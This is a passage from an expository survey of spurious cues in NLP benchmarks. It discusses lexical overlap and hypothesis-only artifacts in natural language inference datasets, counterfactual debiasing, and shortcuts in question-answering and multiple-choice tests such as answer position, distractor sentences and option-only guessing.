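Sun and colleagues compare these figures with the 33.3% that each label should receive. But GPT-5.1 also predicted neutral too rarely in groups they selected for other reasons, such as a short hypothesis, so this may be a general tendency. The difference between the two rows is better evidence of a link with overlap, although high-overlap and low-overlap pairs also differ in other ways that could affect the predictions.

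Rajaee and colleagues also investigated where the familiar bias comes from. Before any NLI training, BERT was right on 57.5% of HANS entailments and 53.1% of non-entailments. After a few dozen training examples, those figures were 98.3% and 3.3%. They conclude that the bias comes from the NLI training. However, BERT scored only 42% on MNLI before that training, so its balanced results on HANS may have been little better than guesses.

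### Two test sets, two verdicts

Joshi and colleagues found that the apparent size of the problem depends heavily on the test. They gave the same models HANS and a set of MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap:

| Model | HANS: entailment | HANS: non-entailment | MNLI pairs: entailment | MNLI pairs: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

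By the HANS results, BERT-base depends almost entirely on overlap. By the MNLI results, it has only a moderate preference for entailment.

Joshi and colleagues explain that a tester who keeps the word overlap high but wants a different label has to change something else. HANS does this with passives and words such as "probably", which they describe as rare in MNLI. A model may therefore fail on HANS because it never learned how these constructions affect entailment.

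Some of the detailed results support them. McCoy and colleagues' BERT model scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, 39% on non-entailments involving "and", and about 50% on clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless". In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got every non-entailed lexical-overlap pair right, but only 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80.0% of the constituent pairs. In all of these pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a model that used only overlap would do equally badly on all of them.

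But rare constructions can't explain the 0%, because "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" are both plain active sentences. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each grammatical pattern they needed. And a model that couldn't interpret a construction should still get some examples right by chance. Scores near zero mean that something biases the model towards entailment, and overlap is the obvious candidate.

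The two test sets also differ in overlap, which is complete in HANS but only above 80% in the MNLI pairs. In one of Rajaee and colleagues' SNLI examples, the premise is about two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball, and the hypothesis changes "men" to "women". The overlap is 92%, and the single new word shows that the hypothesis doesn't follow. A model could do well on such pairs by predicting entailment unless a new word changes the meaning. The same strategy would fail on HANS, where the hypotheses contain no new words.

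Rajaee and colleagues' results fit this explanation closely. On SNLI non-entailments, BERT scored 83.0% when overlap was nearly complete and 13.3% when it was complete. This is almost the same gap that Joshi and colleagues found between MNLI and HANS, but here both groups come from ordinary captions. BERT and RoBERTa also did better on HANS non-entailments (29.3% and 48.2%) than on SNLI non-entailments with complete overlap. If unusual grammar were the main obstacle, we would expect them to do worse on HANS.

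Rajaee and colleagues caution that SNLI contains labelling errors, especially in small groups like this one. If a worker who meant to write a neutral hypothesis repeated part of the caption, a model that correctly predicts entailment is marked wrong. Relabelling these pairs by hand would show how often this happened. If most of them were mislabelled, Joshi and colleagues' explanation would become much more plausible.

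## Is what the hypothesis says on its own spurious evidence?

Unlike lexical overlap, hypothesis-only cues involve just one of the two texts. For example, a reader who sees the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" can make a good guess at the label without seeing the premise.

### Guessing without the premise

In 2018, three groups of researchers measured how accurate such guesses can be. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on hypotheses and their labels alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* reports the same test with InferSent, a neural network. Tsuchiya, in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate clue. The table compares their accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label, in percent.

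| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | fastText | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| SNLI | InferSent | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| SNLI | Naive Bayes | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | fastText | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| MNLI | InferSent | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SICK | Naive Bayes | 56.7 | 56.7 |

Given only the hypothesis, InferSent did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. One of the four exceptions was SICK, whose sentences describe photographs from the same collection that SNLI used. But fixed rules produced SICK's sentences, so nobody wrote them to fit a label, which Tsuchiya thinks may explain the difference.

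A hypothesis-only score needs careful interpretation even when it is close to the full score. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a dataset built in three rounds by writers who tried to fool a model. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa scored 42.6% and 41.5% from the hypotheses alone, and only 43.3% and 43.0% with the premises included. The premises hardly helped because the pairs were so difficult, not because the hypotheses gave the labels away.

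Hypotheses written by language models contain even stronger cues than those written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, write new hypotheses for SNLI's captions using SNLI's instructions. BERT classifiers that saw only these hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. For each model, ten words were enough for a Naive Bayes classifier to exceed 60% accuracy.

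The table lists some telltale words from their training data. Each percentage is the share of a word's occurrences that have the label, and the number in brackets is how often the word occurs.

| Label | SNLI's workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Humans 95% (128), activity 83% (47) | outdoors 97% (8,182), person 85% (11,764) |
| Neutral | tall 85% (418), favorite 88% (180) | friends 94% (3,439), enjoying 85% (2,073) |
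| Contradiction | sleeping 84% (1,747), cats 89% (199) | swimming 92% (16,281), cat 90% (1,875) |

By these counts, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels and with 92.7% of SNLI's, so labeling errors were not the problem.

### General words and added detail

Some of these words predict the label because of what they mean. Suppose that one hypothesis, H, entails a more general one, H′. Every premise that entails H then also entails H′. For a premise drawn at random,

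Pr(premise entails H) ≤ Pr(premise entails H′).

"There are animals outdoors" follows from any caption that entails "There are poodles outdoors", and from many others, no matter who writes the sentences. General words such as "animals" and "outdoors" also pass the counterfactual test for real evidence. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but replacing "animals" with "poodles" makes the pair neutral.

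Negation reverses the effect of a more general word, as in the pairs that Rozanova and colleagues studied. "No animals are outdoors" is harder to entail than "No dogs are outdoors". A classifier that treats "animals" as evidence for entailment therefore relies on the fact that most hypotheses are positive statements.

Adding detail to a hypothesis makes it harder to entail. A caption that entails "A tall man is waiting for his friends" must also entail "A man is waiting", but not the reverse. Logic does not explain why detail is a sign of neutral pairs in particular, however, because a detailed claim is also easier to contradict. The link to neutral pairs comes from the writing task. A worker who needs a contradiction can change the activity, while a worker who needs a neutral sentence has to add something that the caption leaves open, such as a height or a motive.

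Gururangan and colleagues found that half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks combined) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. But sentence length is a by-product with no effect of its own, since padding a hypothesis with "it is the case that" doesn't change its label.

Word frequency is a less obvious by-product. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) looked up how common the verbs in each premise and hypothesis are in ordinary English. The averages below use their scale, where higher means more common.

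| Dataset | Entailment: premise | Entailment: hypothesis | No entailment: premise | No entailment: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |

In each dataset, the verbs in hypotheses that follow from their premises are more common than the verbs in hypotheses that do not. The difference is large in Levy/Holt, a set of short statements with one verb phrase each, and small in MNLI.

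Cheng and colleagues' results link frequency to generality, but only loosely. In WordNet, a dictionary that records which words are more general than others, the general verb of a pair has an average frequency of 12.18 and the specific verb 4.13. For example, "talk" is more common than "whisper", and whispering to someone entails talking to them. They also counted general and specific terms in two of the datasets. In one of these, Levy/Holt, general terms outnumbered specific ones by 92 to 65 in the entailments, while specific terms outnumbered general ones by 101 to 56 in the other pairs.

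Frequency fails the counterfactual test, because replacing "buy" with the rarer "purchase" doesn't change whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Models nevertheless seem to use it. Llama 3 70B scored 84.3 on Levy/Holt pairs that fit the frequency pattern and 70.6 on pairs that reverse it, on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Cheng and colleagues didn't change a word's frequency while keeping its meaning fixed, so some of the gap may arise because the reversed pairs are harder for other reasons.

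### Plausible and implausible sentences

Some hypotheses are likely to be true whatever the premise. One of the ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* asks about the participants in an event, with hypotheses of the form "X was sentient". InferSent correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without seeing the premise. It scored 94.4% on the sentience questions, where always guessing the most common label would score 76.3%. Across the whole dataset, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that had read the premises.

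This is knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the sample, and changing "experts" to "the campaign" changes the answer. The study calls a model that uses this knowledge "not strictly wrong", but recommends that researchers separate these cases from those that require the premise.

Whether plausibility should count depends on the definition of entailment. Under the possible-worlds definition, the premise about the two dogs and the hypothesis "Paris is the capital of France" are a neutral pair, because the dogs could run through a field in a world where France had another capital. A typical reader might call the pair an entailment because the hypothesis is certainly true. Glickman and colleagues proposed in 2005 that a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. On that definition, a well-known fact is almost impossible to entail, so high plausibility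 would count against entailment.

### Habits that carry no meaning

Other cues reflect only how the writer worked. Of the hypotheses Mistral wrote that contain the capitalised word "There", 99% are labelled entailment. "There are dogs in a field" means the same as "Dogs are in a field", so replacing one with the other should never change the label. Proebsting and Poliak point out that language models often copy features of the examples in their prompts, and SNLI's example of an entailment begins with "There". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the same example influenced the human workers, since it also contains "animals" and "outdoors".

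Bad grammar was a cue of the label in FrameNet Plus, another of the ten datasets. Its makers created hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and wrong substitutions produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations." A poor substitution can both spoil the grammar and break the entailment. Grammar and label therefore have a common cause, and correcting a verb ending would not fix a wrong paraphrase.

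### "Cat" and "sleeping"

The most suspicious words in SNLI predict the label partly through their meaning and partly through workers' writing habits. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the link between "cat" and contradiction to the many photographs of dogs, and note that "sleeping" contradicts any activity. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* adds that people who post photographs mostly show activities, so a worker can contradict almost any caption by saying its subject is asleep. Both studies treat this as a writing strategy, but it works only because the sentence is false of most captions. That makes the word evidence of contradiction even apart from workers' habits.

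Suppose there are 1,000 captions, each about one man. In 900 he is doing something that requires him to be awake, in 40 he is asleep, and 60 leave it open. If the caption and the hypothesis describe the same man, the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" contradicts 900 captions, follows from 40 and is neutral for 60. Pairing it with a random caption would then produce a contradiction 90% of the time, even if nobody intended one. If the two texts may describe different men, nearly all 1,000 pairs are neutral, and the hypothesis on its own is no longer evidence of a contradiction.

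SNLI's workers did not attach hypotheses at random. They wrote one for each label, so the strength of the cue also depends on how often they chose the word when it fitted:

| How often workers use "sleeping" where it fits | Contradictions | Entailments | Neutral pairs | Share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time for every label | 45 | 2 | 3 | 90% |
| 50% for entailments, 5% for the rest | 45 | 20 | 3 | 66% |
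| 50% for entailments, 10% for contradictions, 5% for neutral pairs | 90 | 20 | 3 | 80% |

Workers' habits affect how often they use the word "sleeping" where the captions allow it. These habits can weaken the word's association with a label as well as strengthen it, because a worker who has to describe a sleeping man truthfully will often reuse the word.

Contradictions involving "cat" depend more heavily on the assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene. A man can't surf and sleep at once, but a caption about a dog doesn't rule out a cat nearby. "A cat is running" contradicts "A dog is running" only if just one animal is running.

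This analysis is not in the sources, but one of them offers a partial check. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) paired hypotheses with premises from other examples, expecting the results to be neutral. In MNLI, all 50 pairs they inspected were neutral. In SNLI, only 70% were, because they followed SNLI's convention of treating "a man" and "the person" as the same individual wherever reasonably possible. In roughly three out of ten SNLI pairs, then, the hypothesis was entailed or contradicted by a caption its writer had never seen. They did not report the results word by word, so nobody has yet shown that "sleeping" is false of most random captions.

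Other evidence suggests that most of the hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI comes from how workers responded to the label they were given, rather than from what the hypotheses mean. If meaning alone gave strong clues to the label, a classifier should also find some in SICK, and in MPE, a dataset whose hypotheses came from real captions instead of from workers writing to fit a label. InferSent found none in either. Both datasets are small (SICK has 4,500 training pairs and SNLI about 549,000), so InferSent could have missed a weak signal, but it probably would not have missed one as strong as SNLI's.

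### Does the task rule this evidence out?

One simple argument that no hypothesis-only cue can be legitimate is that an NLI label describes a relation between two texts, and nobody can establish that relation from one text alone. Tsuchiya illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." It follows from a premise about two boys swimming there, contradicts one about two women, and is neutral if the premise says that two girls are playing basketball. Tsuchiya infers that if a dataset has no hidden bias, nobody should be able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

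But one side of a relation can be informative. If we know only that a woman is two metres tall, we can safely bet that she is taller than the next person to walk through the door. For NLI, with P for the premise and H for the hypothesis,

p(label | H) = Σ p(label | P, H) × p(P | H),

where the sum runs over all premises. The first factor is the verdict on each complete pair. The second is how often each premise accompanies this hypothesis, which depends on the choice of photographs and on the writers. The result will almost never be the same for every hypothesis, so Tsuchiya's standard is too strict. A sensible reader who has to guess should use this prior.

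However, the second factor no longer matters once the reader knows the premise. Someone who has read "A man dozes on a bench" needs no statistics about how often captions show people asleep. The prior is useful only while something remains uncertain, for example because the premise is vague or the reader has not fully understood it. Even then, its usefulness depends on how closely the new pairs resemble those it was learned from. A prior learned from photographs of active people would mislead a fact-checker, whose search results often concern someone else.

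In fact-checking, too, a prior based on the claim alone can be about the wrong question. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model can predict labels from claims alone in FEVER because annotators took shortcuts when inventing the claims. In Liar and MultiFC, the claims come from real events and the cue reflects political viewpoints. The paper considers FEVER's cue more problematic, which is reasonable if the goal is to guess which claims are false. But if the goal is to decide whether a given passage supports a claim, both cues are irrelevant.

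### Subtracting the hypothesis's effect

Some researchers try to remove the prior after training. The method comes from systems that answer questions about images, which may answer that bananas are yellow even when the ones in the picture are green. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) draws a causal graph with one path directly from the question to the answer and another through the question and image combined. The total effect is how much the answer scores change when the system receives the question and image instead of blank inputs. The natural direct effect is how much they change when the direct path receives the real question but the combined path stays blank. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves the part that depends on the image.

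*Causal Walk* (2024) describes the equivalent for fact-checking by Xu and colleagues, who subtract the output of a claim-only model from that of a model that reads claim and evidence. Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, give a version that works on any finished model:

corrected score = full model's score − c × cue-only model's score,

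where c sets how much to subtract.

Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and a hypothesis-only model gives it 0.10 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.80 for contradiction. With c = 0.5, these invented scores show what can happen:

| Caption | Correct label | Full model (entailment / neutral / contradiction) | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man dozes on a bench | Entailment | 0.40 / 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.05 / 0.10 |
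| A man on a bench squints at the sky | Contradiction | 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.05 / 0.20 |

The correction rescues the first answer and spoils the second. It helps overall only if the full model leans on the hypothesis too much.

Subtraction has produced small gains in practice. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues' cues for NLI were forms of word overlap, so their MNLI results provide little evidence about hypothesis-only cues. Their fact-checking cues included negation phrases and telltale words, and subtraction raised BERT's accuracy from 57.4% to 58.0% on a version of FEVER designed to make the claim alone uninformative, and from 86.3% to 86.5% on FEVER itself.

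The method makes strong assumptions about the direct arrow, which points to the model's prediction in its graph. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues infer that this arrow exists because a model can beat chance from the cue alone, but that shows only an association in the data. In a graph of the correct label, the hypothesis has no path to the label that bypasses the premise, since the label comes from comparing the two.

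The subtraction also assumes that a separately trained model measures what the full model does with the hypothesis, and that the effects of the two routes add up. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues acknowledge that this additivity is guaranteed only for linear models, which neural networks are not. The subtraction also treats every effect along the arrow as unwanted. A hypothesis-only model favours entailment for "There are animals outdoors" partly because the sentence claims so little, and the subtraction removes that effect along with the effect of the opening word "There".

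### Do models ignore the premise?

All of this matters less if models that see both the premise and the hypothesis use both. In an early study, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only fastText's cues would get every hard pair wrong, so the best model must have been using the premise much of the time.

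A more direct test removes the premise. When Tsuchiya replaced every word of the premises with a symbol for "unknown word", two neural networks trained on full SNLI pairs still scored 54.1% and 48.6%. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), deleting MNLI's premises reduced the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to about 35%, no better than always guessing the most common label, while an older network still scored 45%. Elazar and colleagues object that such results are hard to interpret, because a model may behave oddly on any input unlike its training data.

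Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, replaced every SNLI premise with "Something is happening." instead of leaving it blank. A RoBERTa model trained for NLI still gave the original label for 51.4% of easy hypotheses and 28.1% of hard ones. They read the gap of 23.3 points as a measure of reliance on the hypothesis, but it somewhat overstates that reliance. With the new premise, the correct label is nearly always neutral, and their percentages imply that 88 of the 276 easy pairs and 70 of the 285 hard ones were neutral originally. A faultless model would therefore score about 32% and 25%, a gap of seven points. RoBERTa's gap is still substantially larger, which shows that the model falls back on the hypothesis when the premise is uninformative.

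Falling back on a prior is different from ignoring a premise that determines the label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore such premises in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand to change the label. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which puts her in a lush green field. The edited premise has her riding the ox through the Sahara, so it entails the hypothesis. The table gives the percentage of edited pairs that a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI labelled correctly, with 50 pairs per cell.

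| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%, while a model that stuck to its guess from the hypothesis would score close to zero. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a student who could cheat but, given the full question, may still learn to answer it properly. The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where the model struggled. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added detail, so the model may have learned that detailed sentences rarely follow from the premise. It may also have struggled because a premise must support every part of a detailed sentence to entail it.

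Elazar and colleagues extended the question to ten datasets. They took pairs that a model had not labelled neutral, replaced each premise with a random one from another pair, and counted how often the prediction changed. Trained models changed 97% to 100% of their predictions on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, and 47% to 82% on MNLI. GPT-3 changed 93% on MNLI with no worked examples in its prompt and 62% with nine. Elazar and colleagues conclude that how much a model attends to the premise varies with the task and the data, and that a strong hypothesis-only cue in a dataset doesn't reliably predict it.

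Failure to use the premise may not explain all the low scores on MNLI. A model may use both texts but label them a contradiction because they describe different things. Its answer will then stay the same if the original label was also contradiction. Chen and colleagues' MNLI-trained model made this mistake on irrelevant search results. RTE has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the same confusion could not lower its scores. Counting the unchanged entailments and contradictions separately would help distinguish a model that doesn't use the premise from one that wrongly treats both texts as descriptions of the same scene.

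## Which cues in question answering are shortcuts, and which are evidence?

In many question-answering tests, a passage plays the role of the premise. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) discusses a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla. In January 1880, two of his uncles raised enough money to help him leave Gospić for Prague, where he was to study. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the answer is "Prague".

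This example comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a span, or unbroken run of words, from the paragraph. Researchers usually score models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when a predicted answer shares some words with the correct one.

Several cues point to "Prague". The question asks for a city, it shares "Tesla" and "1880" with the right sentence, and that sentence comes first. If the question were multiple choice, the wording of the options might help too. The counterfactual test gives different results for these cues.

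### The type of answer

If we change the question to "Who helped Tesla leave in 1880?", the answer becomes his uncles. The answer type the question asks for therefore has a high PN, but several candidates often have that type. For example, "What city did Tesla leave in 1880?" also asks for a city, and the answer is Gospić.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, studied a heuristic that picks a phrase of the right answer type close to words from the question. In one example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage gives dates for two palaces and the church, and the heuristic picks "1688-1692", which comes right after the church's name.

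A simple model designed around this heuristic scored 56.2 F1 on SQuAD, and FastQA, a stronger model from the same paper, scored 76.3. Among the FastQA answers inspected, the heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct ones and accounted for 35 of 55 mistakes. Asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, for example, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which was in the same sentence.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave a neural network called BiDAF only the beginning of each SQuAD question. It scored 77.2 F1 with the whole question, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. With two words, it got at least half credit on 22.4% of questions.

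Sometimes a passage contains only one phrase of the type that the question asks for. For example, "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" is easy to answer if the passage contains a single date. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) counts such questions as solvable by a type-matching shortcut. But picking the only date is sound reasoning if the reader knows that the passage contains the answer, as SQuAD guarantees. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so the only date might belong to some other event. Whether type matching is a shortcut therefore depends on what the task allows a reader to assume.

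### Words shared by the question and the passage

A sentence that answers a question usually mentions the same things as the question, so the two tend to share words. Sugawara and colleagues checked how often the answer appears in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, and how well the BiDAF model did when the answer was in that sentence and when it wasn't.

| Dataset | What the question's writer had read | Sentences per passage | Answer in most similar sentence | F1 on those questions | F1 on the rest |
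|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage | 5.2 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | A headline | 30.3 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | Neither (quiz questions) | 28.5 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 |

SQuAD's question writers could see the passage and copy its wording, which probably strengthens the cue. But TriviaQA's questions came from quizzes, and the sentence most similar to the question still contains the answer about six times as often as expected by chance. That chance rate, one in 28.5, assumes each answer appears only once. Some answers appear several times, so the true advantage is smaller. Still, the association probably doesn't come only from writers' habits.

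Overlap is again a relation between two texts, so a tester can't remove it without changing words. But the tester can add to the passage a sentence that resembles the question, and leave the sentence that contains the answer unchanged. As long as the new sentence doesn't answer the question, the correct answer stays the same.

Jia and Liang built such distracting sentences in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they first changed key words, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". They then chose a fake answer, "Central Park", and turned the question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that conflicted with the right answer. Jia and Liang added the remaining sentences to the end of the passage.

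The table shows the average F1 of sixteen published models and the score of human readers. In the "worst sentence" test, the researchers tried up to five distractors and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

| Passage | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With one random distractor | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the worst distractor | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row gives the fairer comparison, because anyone given several attempts at a question will sometimes make a mistake. One distractor lowered the models' scores by about 29 points and people's by about three. Jia and Liang studied four models most closely, and 96.6% of those models' wrong answers on the worst distractors came from the added sentence.

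Overlap doesn't explain all of this. Each distractor also contained a fake answer, usually of the right type. In another test, Jia and Liang searched for harmful ten-word strings of only common English words, without trying to copy the question. The four models' average F1 still fell from 75.7 to 46.1. Words shared between the question and the original passage also helped the models resist distraction. The original passage repeated four consecutive words of the question in 41.5% of the cases where one version of BiDAF kept its correct answer, but in only 21.0% of the cases where it switched to a wrong one.

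Lexical overlap helps a model find the right sentence, but the model must still check whether that sentence answers the question. The models that failed to do this date from 2017 or earlier, and their scores can't be used to judge current systems.

### The position of the answer

Moving the sentence about Prague to the end of the passage doesn't change where Tesla went. For most factual questions, position has a PN of about zero. It can matter in some cases, such as when a question asks what a character did last in a story told in order, or when a sentence contains a "he" that loses its meaning when the sentence is moved.

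Position can still help predict the answer. In SQuAD's training data, 28,263 of 87,599 answers (32%) are in the first sentence, although the average passage has about five sentences. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT only on those 28,263 questions and compared its F1 score with those of BERT models trained on other samples.

| Training questions | All test questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer later |
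|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with answers in the first sentence | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| Random sample of the same size | 85.1 | – | – |
| All of SQuAD | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

The first row shows that BERT can learn to predict answers almost only in the position where they appeared in training. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the training passages, the overall score recovered to 81.9. The last row, which matters more for ordinary use, shows that BERT trained on all of SQuAD did equally well wherever the answer was, so a moderate imbalance in the data did not noticeably bias it.

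Ko and colleagues object to the position cue because the answers in later passages may be elsewhere. In news, reporters conventionally put the main fact first, so a hurried reader who wants to know what an article is about should start at the top. Who-did-What, a dataset built from news articles, even leaves out some questions to defeat the strategy of always choosing the first person named. Expecting the answer near the beginning of a news article is a sensible prior, like a guess from the hypothesis alone, and a full reading replaces it.

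Training meant to reduce a model's reliance on overlap can also teach it a position cue. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with distractors at the end, and its F1 on their worst-distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the test distractors to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. They concluded that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

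### Withholding the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, adapted the hypothesis-only test to question answering. They made the question useless by pairing each passage with a random question, and made the passage useless by replacing it with random words and scattering the possible answers among them. The figures are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy in percent for the other datasets.

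| Dataset | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

In the Children's Book Test, the model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills a gap in the next one. A missing preposition usually depends on the words around it, so a reader who knows English hardly needs the story. The question-only score shows that preposition items are a poor test of reading a story, but a model that answers them from the surrounding words is using real evidence.

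Kaushik and Lipton single out SQuAD as unusually well designed, but Jia and Liang had already halved models' scores on it by adding one sentence to each passage. The two results are compatible because overlap is a relation between the question and the passage, and a test that withholds either one can't reveal it. A low partial-input score therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

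### Multiple choice without the question

In multiple choice, the options can carry cues. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from three benchmarks. ARC tests school science, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the models clearly beat always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the difference in style may have revealed the answers.

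The three researchers tested several explanations:

- To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they kept the question but made the options blank, identical or absent. The models were hardly ever better than the baseline, and then only barely.
- To check whether single options gave the answer away, they had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than seeing all four, so the models were probably comparing options.
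- To check whether the models could work out the missing question, they had each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly on ARC and MMLU. In 43 cases where Llama 2 chose the right answer on ARC and its question was answerable, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models can also answer questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models this way, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. They also read three models' written reasoning. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the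 original 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. The models may have seen some of these public questions in training, although none of the guesses repeated the original word for word. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer.

One of their examples shows how to test an option cue directly. The question is which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is still the right answer, Gemini chose the bottle. Being the odd one out therefore had no effect on which option was correct. Even a skilful guess at the question is no substitute for reading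 it, because the same four options would have a different answer if the question were "Which of these keeps food cold?"

Option length is another cue that is not evidence for an answer. According to *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025), models from 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4o scored higher when the correct option was longer and lower when a wrong option was longer.

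The content of the options is evidence. The task is to choose the best option, so replacing a wrong one with something better changes the correct answer. A model that rejects "spiders eat grass" because it is false is using evidence, even if it has not seen the question.

### Do option cues invalidate the scores?

Option-only accuracy exaggerates how much cues inflate ordinary scores, because a model may also know the answers it could have guessed. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions. If it guesses the rest at random among four options, it will score 85%. If it guesses them as well as GPT-5 did on ARC without the questions, it will score about 91%, so the cues would add six points. They would probably add less in practice, since questions that are hard to answer may also be hard to guess.

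The evidence on real benchmarks is mixed. In a 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues, most models did far better on ARC and MMLU with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions, however, three models scored about the same either way when they answered without reasoning first. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares ten language models' scores on flawed and sound questions. The models did not score consistently higher on questions with shortcuts, but they scored lower on questions that broke two or more rules of good question writing. Poor writing may therefore distort some benchmarks more than shortcuts do.

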